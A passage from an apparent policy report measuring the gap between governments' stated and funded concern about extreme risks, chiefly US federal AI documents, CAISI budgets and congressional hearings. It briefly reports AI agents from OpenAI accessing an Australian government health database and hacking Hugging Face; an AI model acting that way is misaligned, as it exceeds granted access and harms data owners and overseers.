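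On 23 September 2026, the day after the General Debate opened, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

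Time on the Council's agenda is scarcer than space in a speech, so the meeting is somewhat better evidence of concern. But ministers can attend a briefing without agreeing to do anything. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Guterres asked for more, including a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Because the United States opposes global control, member states would find it hard to create a framework that binds the companies building the most advanced systems.

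The scientific panel and the governments' dialogue are more lasting than a single meeting, but the Assembly created both a year before the 2026 speeches. The panel has already produced work on loss of control, though it can only inform governments.

Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the two countries had also reached a narrow deal outside the UN, involving talks on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. A researcher who had only Trump's speech would probably have classed the United States as opposed to international action on AI, but the speech rejected global control, which leaves room for a deal between two governments. As with Iran in 2013, the public speeches were a poor guide to what the two sides were prepared to negotiate. The channel will be a stronger sign of actual concern if either government uses it to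 report an incident it would rather have kept quiet.

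## Artificial intelligence risk in United States federal documents and spending

Speeches are evidence only of what governments say about artificial intelligence. For the United States, there is also a count of the AI risks that federal documents cover, and budgets show what Congress and the president will pay for. These two kinds of evidence allow a comparison of stated and actual concern within one government.

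### What 684 federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI policy run by a research centre at Georgetown University. A language model scored each document on 24 AI risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A document scored 1 if it didn't mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 if it set out clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

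From these scores Hung and colleagues calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents that mention the risk / all 684 documents

depth = documents that cover the risk in detail / documents that mention it

For example, 332 documents mention weaknesses that let attackers break into or manipulate AI systems, and 73 cover them in detail. System security therefore has a breadth of 48.5% (332/684) and a depth of 22.0% (73/332).

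| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that cover it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
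| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Only 10 documents, or 1.5% of the collection, discuss AI pursuing its own goals in detail, though this is the category closest to a loss of human control. Toxic content and environmental harm are mentioned in equal numbers of documents, but one gets far more detailed treatment than the other, a difference that counting only mentions would not have shown.

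Extreme risks span several categories, which can overlap. For example, a document about an AI system that could help to build a biological weapon might count under dangerous capabilities, mass harm or both. The share of documents that mention at least one of dangerous capabilities, mass harm and AI pursuing its own goals could therefore be as low as 18% (if the largest category contains the other two) or as high as 40% (if they never overlap). Some of those documents concern ordinary cyberattacks, which are far less severe than a global catastrophe.

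The collection also includes documents to which losing control of AI is irrelevant, such as a section of a flood-forecasting law that covers a hydrology fellowship and names AI as a possible research priority. The 5.6% figure therefore understates how often officials raise the subject when it is relevant. A fairer denominator would be the number of documents that deal with general-purpose AI models.

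The figure for AI agents looks worse since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Federal authorities had written almost nothing about that kind of risk, although experts surveyed in late 2025 had rated several sectors as highly vulnerable to it.

### Comparing attention with vulnerability

The expert ratings come from a Delphi survey, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. In three rounds, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues compared these ratings with how often the documents on a risk mention the sector:

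normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) / 4

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector / documents that mention the risk

attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share

For fraud in finance, the experts' median rating was 5, so the normalised vulnerability is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 20% also mention finance, so the attention divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A positive divergence means that a sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest, and a negative divergence means it gets more.

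To get one score for each sector, Hung and colleagues squared its 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root:

sector score = √[(AD₁² + AD₂² + … + AD₂₄²) / 24]

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. With only two risks, divergences of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.58, while two divergences of 0.5 would give 0.50. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector can score higher because some of its risks get too much attention, though most of the divergences are positive. Finance scored highest of any sector, and experts gave it the maximum rating for 17 of the 24 risks.

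A second version of the score takes depth into account. It replaces the sector share with

coverage = √(sector share × adjusted depth)

where adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 keeps coverage above zero when all the mentions are brief. Depth here means the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that cover the pair in detail. For fraud in finance, finance's overall depth of 38.7% can serve as a rough substitute. Adjusted depth is then 0.45, coverage is √(0.20 × 0.45) = 0.30, and the divergence is 0.70.

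Accounting for depth narrowed the gap, even though most documents that mention finance say little about it. The formula averages the two figures, so a moderate depth raises coverage for sectors that few documents mention and lowers it for sectors that many mention. With the same depth, a sector share of 60% would give coverage of only 52%. This probably helps explain why the gaps for national security and the information industry widened when Hung and colleagues added depth. Finance and health care still had the largest gaps.

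Hung and colleagues warn against treating these scores as measurements of a regulatory gap, because vulnerability ratings and shares of documents are not on a common scale. For a sector rated 5, the divergence would be zero only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector, which would not be a sensible goal for a legislature. Most divergences are positive for this reason alone, so the ranking of sectors is more informative than the size of the scores.

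The archive also leaves out most laws that don't mention AI. Someone who clones a banker's voice to steal money is still committing fraud under much older laws, and regulators already supervise banks closely. The 0.80 for fraud in finance may therefore be a poor measure of how well bank customers are protected. The archive leaves out secret documents too, which matters most for national security.

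The collection also gives a bill with one sponsor the same weight as a law or a major executive order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts only 25 AI-related laws passed by the United States from 2016 to 2025. Although the two projects count differently, much of the legislation among the 684 documents probably never became law, so the collection is better evidence of stated concern than of actual concern.

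The scores also can't show whether the government neglects extreme risks, because they rank sectors, not risks. They suggest that documents about fraud mention finance too rarely, but they can't show whether the 38 documents that discuss AI pursuing its own goals are too few. A researcher could examine that by comparing the documents with ratings of the risks themselves, since the same experts judged how severe and how likely each risk was.

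### What the government spends

The United States government spent about $20.4 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, including almost $5.9 billion in 2024. Most of the 2024 money was research grants, mainly from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The Department of Defense accounted for nearly three-quarters of the $810 million in contracts and similar agreements. Stanford HAI doesn't separate research on the dangers of AI from research that uses AI for medicine or defence, so the total is evidence of the government's interest in AI but not of its concern about those dangers.

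Spending on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI systems, is more relevant. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 budget year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which at most $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is less than 0.2% of what the government spent on AI in 2024, and about a thirtieth of what NASA requested for planetary defence.

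The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, gives the figure as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $0.9 million in routine adjustments. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts.

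The request would expand CAISI while cutting NIST's overall budget by 54%. Two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added, but without those projects the cut is still 28%. Expanding CAISI despite the cut suggests that the administration values it, as it seems to value NASA's asteroid telescope.

It is less clear that the administration values CAISI as protection against catastrophe. Gates and Szakal list American dominance over foreign competitors among the aims of the expansion, along with tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models. The House Science Committee adds $5 million for research and published evaluations, partly to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". Neither list mentions loss of control. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is useful whatever the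 motive for funding it.

The government has announced much larger sums for using AI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In October the White House announced $2.4 billion for the consortium behind the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). The two announcements may overlap. Even spread over ten years, the Genesis money would come to $240 million a year, more than eight times the amount requested for CAISI.

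CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The OpenAI incident happened that same month, when the government most needed an experienced person in the job. A budget table would not show this vacancy, though a resignation is weak evidence about an institution's concern.

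Britain spends more than the United States on this kind of testing. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. That budget is almost nine times CAISI's for 2026, in an economy roughly an eighth the size. Yet British public bodies awarded only $454 million in AI contracts in 2024, about half the American figure for contracts and similar agreements, which excludes more than $5 billion in grants. Comparing the two institutions' budgets probably exaggerates the difference in testing, because American defence and intelligence agencies may test AI systems under other budgets.

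### Why a small budget does not prove indifference

For some risks, the government pays for nearly all protection. Companies don't create the risk from asteroids, so hardly anyone would pay to look for them if NASA didn't. With AI, a government can require the companies that create the risk to pay for reducing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires ten companies to spend $50 million each on safety tests, and the government pays 20 inspectors a total of $4 million to check the results. The country would be spending $504 million on the risk, but less than 1% of that would appear in the government's budget. A researcher who looked only at public spending would conclude that the government hardly cared.

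For example, California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can adopt such rules without building a large testing centre, but passing them still takes legislators' time and may anger an important industry.

A small budget is stronger evidence of indifference when a government also has few binding rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal money to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. The order left states free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI, but Stanford HAI's list of these exceptions does not include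 catastrophic risks.

These decisions make it hard to argue that the federal government had a small safety budget because it was relying on strict rules. The government's actual concern about extreme AI risks looked low at the start of 2026. The decisions don't prove that officials were indifferent, since some may have sincerely believed that regulation would slow useful research or let China get ahead.

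Counting regulations would not have shown this change, because an order adds one to the count whether it creates a safeguard or repeals one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* recorded 25 federal AI regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The next edition recorded 58 in 2025, although the government had moved from adding safeguards to removing obstacles. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58, including the order that replaced Biden's policy.

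### Bills and presidential statements in 2026

Stanford HAI counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. In the United States, the number of proposed federal AI bills has also risen, but few have passed.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The vote is stronger evidence of commitment than a speech supporting the centre, because a law would make it harder for a later administration to close it.

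The money was harder to agree on. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration had requested for 2027. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman supported an increase and promised to work on the figure later.

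Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for not choosing between $80 million and $100 million, but a weaker one for settling on $20 million, which the sponsor thought was too little for the centre's responsibilities. The unanimous vote shows that nobody on the committee objected to having a testing centre, but the withdrawn amendment suggests that members were less willing to argue over its funding.

Most of the other bills the committee approved that day would fund training and research or set up voluntary programmes, such as one for tracking flaws in AI systems. Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that included safety provisions for the most advanced models and would have overridden many state AI laws. Under the scoring that Hung and colleagues used, a bill like this could count as detailed coverage of an AI risk even if it removed stronger state protections.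 Whether it raised or lowered protection would depend on which state laws it replaced.

The president's words are an even less reliable guide to what the government does. In spring 2026, months before Trump mocked fears of AI at the UN, the administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. This suggests the administration was more concerned about AI than the speech implied.

The requested increase had not become law by 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 budget year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the bill that covers NIST, was still a committee draft.

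### Familiar legal categories

Hung and colleagues suggest that officials find it easier to write rules for risks that match existing legal categories, such as privacy and computer security. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The act involves an identifiable victim, a recognisable offence and a clear duty, but lawmakers have no such model for a law against losing control of an AI system.

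The breadth figures support this explanation. Privacy appears in 184 documents and system security in 332, compared with 38 for AI pursuing its own goals. The depth figures mostly don't support it. Of the documents that mention privacy, 26.1% cover it in detail, nearly the same as the 26.3% for AI pursuing its own goals. The share is lower for system security, at 22.0%, and higher for dangerous capabilities, at 32.5%. Discrimination, which has a long legal history, fits the explanation well, at 42.5%.

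Familiar categories may therefore affect whether officials mention a risk more than whether they propose concrete measures against it. Alternatively, people who mention an unusual risk may be more likely to care about it, which would raise its depth. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals also depends on only ten detailed documents. If the language model had wrongly classed four of them as detailed, the depth would fall to 16%.

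California's law also shows that legislators can regulate an unfamiliar risk without agreeing on how to measure it. They can require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, as regulators already do in industries such as aviation.

### Industry influence and the belief that AI is inevitable

Companies have become much more prominent in congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at such hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. The share from a mixed group that includes charities and campaigners also grew, to 38%, so companies did not simply displace their critics. Congress may invite companies because they build most of the advanced systems and know the most about them.

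*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed the themes in about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. It found that industry witnesses and senators often shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect the country's values.

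The belief in inevitability could affect policy directly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Legislators who think nobody can slow a technology have little reason to consider laws to slow it. They can still support testing, licences or penalties for harm, so the belief explains the lack of a pause better than it does CAISI's small budget.

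Leach argues that senators took up the industry's ideas, but the hearings can't show who influenced whom. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same metaphor at the first. Booker might have picked it up from companies elsewhere, or both might have been repeating a cliché. To show influence, a researcher would need to track senators' views before and after they met company representatives, and compare any changes with those among colleagues who had no such meetings.

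The number of witnesses is also uncertain. Leach gives 21 in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Industry witnesses were therefore either slightly less than half of the total or a clear majority, depending on which count is correct.

Industry witnesses also warned of catastrophe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Company influence therefore explains silence about extreme risks poorly, though it may help explain why concern so rarely led to binding rules. Leach is more worried that talk of future benefits hides present harms, such as discrimination and energy use. The federal documents partly fit that worry. Only two cover environmental harm in detail and only one covers the concentration of power and wealth in detail, but 37 do so for discrimination.

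### Rivalry with China

At the Senate hearings, company representatives and senators also warned about China. Rijul Gupta, who runs an AI company, urged Congress not to copy China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the values of the Communist Party. If officials see AI mainly as a contest with China, they will probably spend the most on winning it and be wary of rules that might slow American companies.

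Federal documents and budgets largely fit this. The documents mention national security more than any other sector. It appears in 415 of the 684, and more than two-thirds of those cover it in detail. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, $235 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise that to $414.2 million.

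| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Provided by Congress |
| CAISI, 2027 | $27–28 million | Requested by the administration |
| CAISI, each year from 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | In a bill approved by a House committee |
| Export control bureau, 2026 | $235 million | Provided by Congress |
| Export control bureau, 2027 | $414.2 million | In a Senate committee's draft |
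| Genesis Mission Consortium | $2.4 billion | Announced by the White House |

The proposed increase for the export bureau, $179.2 million, is more than ten times the increase requested for CAISI. The bureau handles many technologies besides AI, so only part of the money would go to controlling exports of AI chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies the spending as protection from foreign adversaries, though export controls might also reduce catastrophic risks by preventing some actors from obtaining powerful systems.

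Rivalry with China can sometimes help safety. It gives the government a reason to test Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI can use the same methods on American ones. It may also be why CAISI was due to grow when most of NIST was not. But support for testing could weaken if officials came to think the results were slowing American companies down.

Industry influence and rivalry with China are hard to tell apart because both encourage light regulation at home. Export controls are an exception, since they may hurt a rival but also cost American chip makers sales. Controls should tighten if rivalry matters more and loosen if industry influence does. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that would have extended controls on advanced chips and some AI models, which is consistent with industry influence. The Senate committee's proposal to spend 76% more on the export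 bureau is more consistent with rivalry, although Congress and the administration may have different priorities.

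## How to build and check a measure of the gap

A researcher can measure the gap between stated and actual concern by comparing how an institution divides its words and its money among the same list of risks. The arithmetic is quick, but it is hard to decide what counts as a mention of a risk and what counts as spending to reduce it, and those decisions can reverse the result.

### Fixing the scope and coding the material

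The researcher first chooses an institution, a period and a list of risks, ideally before seeing any data. The same institution should both make the statements and set the spending. If a researcher compares an American president's speeches with a budget that Congress passed, part of the gap will reflect disagreement between the president and Congress. The period needs to cover several years because budgets change slowly. The list should include risks that the institution may ignore completely, or the researcher will miss the worst neglect.

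The researcher then collects every text of a chosen kind, such as all of a government's annual policy speeches, whether or not they mention a catastrophe. People or software code each passage for the risk it mentions, its stance, and whether it makes a concrete commitment, meaning an action with a responsible body, a deadline or a sum of money attached. Some invented passages show why a count of mentions isn't enough:

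| Invented passage | Risk | Stance | Concrete commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will transform our schools." | AI | Not about danger | No |
| "People who say AI will kill us are selling fear." | AI | Dismisses the danger | No |
| "We must never again be unprepared for a pandemic." | Pandemics | Warns | No |
| "The health ministry will test its pandemic plan by June and publish the results." | Pandemics | Warns | Yes |

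A bare count would give AI and pandemics two mentions each, although only the pandemic passages express concern.

The researcher takes the same care with spending, sorting each budget line by whether it is meant to prevent a catastrophe, limit the damage from one, or do something else. A missile submarine, an early-warning radar and a team of arms-control negotiators all relate to nuclear war, but they don't all exist to make it less likely. If a line serves several purposes, as the American firefighter grants did, the researcher can split it by a published rule or report the results both ways.

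### Topic codes, word lists and language models

The best-established system for coding policy texts is the Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of Baumgartner and Jones's work on American politics. Research teams in many countries use a shared list of about 20 major topics and more than 200 subtopics to classify laws, hearings, speeches and budgets. A trained coder usually gives each item one subtopic. Because the same codes apply to speeches and budgets, a researcher can compare what a government says about health with what it spends on health over decades.

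However, the project has no topic for existential risk. Coders put nuclear weapons under defence and epidemics under health, and both topics also include a lot of material unrelated to global catastrophes. A researcher could use the topics to narrow the search, but would still have to read the defence and health items and code them for extreme risk.

Word lists are faster, and anyone can repeat the search. But they miss passages that use other words, such as passages in UN reports about "biosecurity", and they pick up passages that use the listed words in another sense. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a database of academic work for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They kept 1,105 after removing documents that shared few or no references with the rest and groups of documents on unrelated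 subjects, such as risks to individual patients.

Researchers usually describe these two kinds of error with two figures:

precision = relevant passages found / all passages found

recall = relevant passages found / all relevant passages

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a model when a risk rarely comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 passages warn of an AI catastrophe. A language model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 passages. Its accuracy is 98%, slightly lower than the 99% that software would score by never flagging anything. Its precision is only 31% (90 of the 288 flagged passages are real warnings), so a researcher who relied on its count would report nearly three times the true number of warnings.

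People can remove the false positives by reading all 288 flagged passages. The ten missed warnings are much harder to find, because a random sample of 500 unflagged passages would contain one of them only about 40% of the time. Searching the unflagged passages with a broad word list and having people read the matches would be more efficient.

*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can code policies. The European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, run a survey in which national respondents describe science and innovation policies by choosing codes from a fixed list. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the web pages that respondents had cited for 845 policies in six countries and asked it to choose the codes. They reported agreement of 84% to 95%.

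That figure overstates the agreement, because a policy counted as agreement if the model and the respondent had at least one code in common. The model also assigned 2,336 codes for policy instruments, such as grants or tax relief, while the respondents assigned only 1,281. Even if the model had assigned every code the respondents did, 45% of its codes would have had no match.

Chance also explains more of the agreement on some questions than on others. For the groups that a policy was meant to help, respondents chose an average of 4.5 codes from a list of 33 and the model chose 5.6. Two people picking that many at random would share at least one code between half and two-thirds of the time, so the 95% agreement on target groups is weaker evidence than it seems. The 85% agreement on policy instruments is better evidence, since random picks would match at most about a fifth of the time. (Some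 codes are much more common than others, which makes chance matches likelier than this on both questions.)

The model did worse when it had to describe a policy's objectives in its own words. A second copy of GPT-4o compared these answers with the respondents' and rated about 36% of them as having no overlap. Cole and colleagues think this often reflects a difference in emphasis, because the model described procedures where people described broader aims. But a measure of concern depends on this kind of judgement about what a text is for. In the same study, models trained to predict GPT-4o's codes scored 98%, which shows that the codes were consistent but not that they were right.

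The whole experiment cost only €447, or about 50 cents a policy, which makes the method attractive, and newer models would probably do better. Agreement was highest for precise codes such as tax relief for company research and lowest for vague ones such as "firms of any age". A researcher should therefore define "loss of control over AI" with examples before asking people or models to look for it.

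*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that results from commercial language models vary with the prompt and from one model to another. A careful study would record the exact model and prompt, repeat the coding with a second model, and publish the range of results. Two people should also code the same sample separately. If they can't agree on what counts as a warning, the model's agreement with either of them is weak evidence that it coded the sample correctly.

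### An invented example

Suppose a government's documents contain 120 warnings about nuclear war, 50 about pandemics and 30 about AI. It spends $90 million, $9 million and $1 million on them respectively. All of these numbers are invented. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the risks' shares of the mentions, and s₁, s₂ and so on are their shares of the spending, then

gap = ½ × (|a₁ − s₁| + |a₂ − s₂| + … + |aₖ − sₖ|)

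| Risk | Share of mentions | Share of spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Pandemics | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and the gap is half of that, 0.30. This is the fraction of the money the government would have to move to make its spending match its words, in this case $30 million from nuclear war to the other two risks. The gap is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the government spends only on risks it never mentions. Here the government appears to talk about pandemics much more than it funds work on them.

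Now suppose that $80 million of the nuclear money pays for missiles and submarines, and that the researcher decides to count this as deterrence instead of risk reduction. Spending on nuclear war falls to $10 million out of a total of $20 million:

| Risk | Share of mentions | Share of spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pandemics | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
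| AI | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The gap falls to 0.20. Pandemics now look overfunded relative to the government's words, and nuclear war has switched from overfunded to underfunded. Only AI is mismatched in the same direction in both tables.

Neither classification is obviously wrong. Supporters of deterrence think that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war, while opponents think they make it possible. A researcher can't settle that dispute by reading budgets, but can show how much depends on it:

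| Nuclear money counted as deterrence | Gap | Pandemics, relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Underfunded |
| $64 million | 0.12 | In line |
| $75 million | 0.11 | Overfunded |
| $80 million | 0.20 | Overfunded |
| $85 million | 0.35 | Overfunded |

Raising the amount counted as deterrence from $75 million to $85 million more than triples the gap, although the government hasn't changed anything it says or does. If the researcher removed 10 of the 30 AI mentions because they dismissed the danger, the original gap would fall only from 0.30 to 0.27. In this example, at least, time spent classifying the nuclear budget would improve the measure more than time spent perfecting the text coding.

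Shares also don't show how much a government spends in total. A government that doubled its spending on all three risks would have the same gap as before, and so would one that cut its spending on all three by 99%. Anyone publishing the gap should include the amounts spent and the difference for each risk alongside it.

### Whether attention leads to spending

If governments usually funded their stated priorities a few years after announcing them, many gaps would be delays rather than signs of insincerity. Research on ordinary policy areas offers some evidence that they do, but less than one might expect.

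*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined the sizes of budget changes in many Western democracies and found that they follow a power function, which means that the frequency of a change falls in proportion to some power of its size. With a power of 2, for example, a change ten times as large would be a hundredth as common. Both parliamentary and presidential systems mixed small changes with occasional jumps, and in most of them increases were more abrupt than cuts.

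Such patterns can't show whether attention causes the jumps. But they mean that a sudden burst of speeches will usually create a gap even if the government is sincere.

Breunig (2011), in *Reduction, Stasis, and Expansion of Budgets in Advanced Democracies*, directly tested the effect of attention on budgets in Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1964 and 1999. He measured how far party manifestos concentrated on a few of nine issues, using an index closely related to the one applied earlier to UN documents, and estimated the effect separately for large cuts, small changes and large increases. When manifestos were more concentrated, large cuts were deeper and large increases were bigger. The effect was up to three times as strong for the increases, and small changes were unaffected.

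This supports the idea that attention matters mainly when budgets jump. But Breunig measured how concentrated attention was overall, not whether the issues parties talked about were the ones that got the money. Data from Italy between 1948 and 2009 allow that comparison. A 1% rise in governing parties' attention to welfare went with a 0.2% rise in welfare spending. The effect for defence was much smaller and less certain, and there was no effect for education or public order.

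Governments can also pass a policy without paying anyone to carry it out. *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues, 2025) calls this "empty responsiveness". It compares new social policies with the growth of social budgets in 15 European countries from 1990 to 2020, allowing for changes in the benefits themselves. New policies came with more money when party manifestos gave more space to the welfare state. The number of citizens who named social issues as a top priority made no clear difference. Governments that faced a high risk of losing the next election provided less money, perhaps because they expected to be out of office before anyone noticed the shortage.

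The result for party attention was fairly weak in the main analysis, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the study for environmental policy, where budgets grew more in countries with more environmental groups per person. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues suggest that citizens can tell whether their child benefit has arrived but can't easily check whether a factory inspector has done the job, so organised groups have to watch on their behalf.

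Catastrophic risks resemble environmental policy in this respect, because voters rarely see preparations such as pandemic plans. If the comparison holds, speeches about these risks will seldom bring money unless an organisation tracks whether it arrives. Tracking alone may not produce the largest budget changes. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, found that the major breaks in the growth of American federal spending between 1791 and 2010 came with wars or economic collapse.

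A researcher should compare what a government says this year with what it spends two or three years later, and repeat the comparison with different delays. Even then, a match wouldn't prove that the statements caused the spending. An outbreak can increase both, and spending can also lead to more statements, because a funded programme produces reports that mention its subject.

### Choosing a benchmark

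A government can match its words to its deeds and still neglect most of the danger. If the invented government cut its warnings until 90% concerned nuclear war, 9% pandemics and 1% AI, the gap between words and deeds would be zero. But if an outside benchmark set the shares at 40%, 20% and 40%, the same formula, with the benchmark in place of the mentions, would give a gap of 0.50. Averaging the two gaps into one score would hide both how well the government's deeds match its words and how well they match the benchmark.

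The most thorough attempt to produce a benchmark is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part. Roughly half were specialists in fields such as AI and biological risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 59 questions, first alone and then in groups, and argued over their forecasts with prizes at stake. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

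*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that the two groups were supposed to converge and didn't. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives these median forecasts for the period to 2100:

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups also ranked the risks differently. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median specialist gave AI 12% and nuclear war 8%, while the median superforecaster gave AI about 2% and nuclear war 4%. If money should be in proportion to probability, a government that splits its money equally between these two risks underfunds AI according to the specialists' forecasts, but nuclear war according to the superforecasters'. Both groups, however, thought AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

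The superforecasters' good record on short-term forecasts is a reason to trust them, but nobody has a record of predicting events 80 years ahead. Both groups also made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median specialist expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025. This doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger, but it is a good reason to update the 2022 figures for AI before using them.

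More recent estimates differ just as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Ord put the total risk at about one in six, with AI contributing 10 percentage points, but he was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, about a twenty-sixth of Ord's figure for AI.

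The estimates agree much more closely on AI's share of the total. The share is about 60% for both Ord and Metaculus, and 38% for the superforecasters, though the last figure is a rough one obtained by dividing their two medians. A benchmark based on shares is therefore less sensitive to the choice of forecaster than one based on absolute probabilities. It can help a government decide how to divide a budget for existential risks, but not how large the budget should be.

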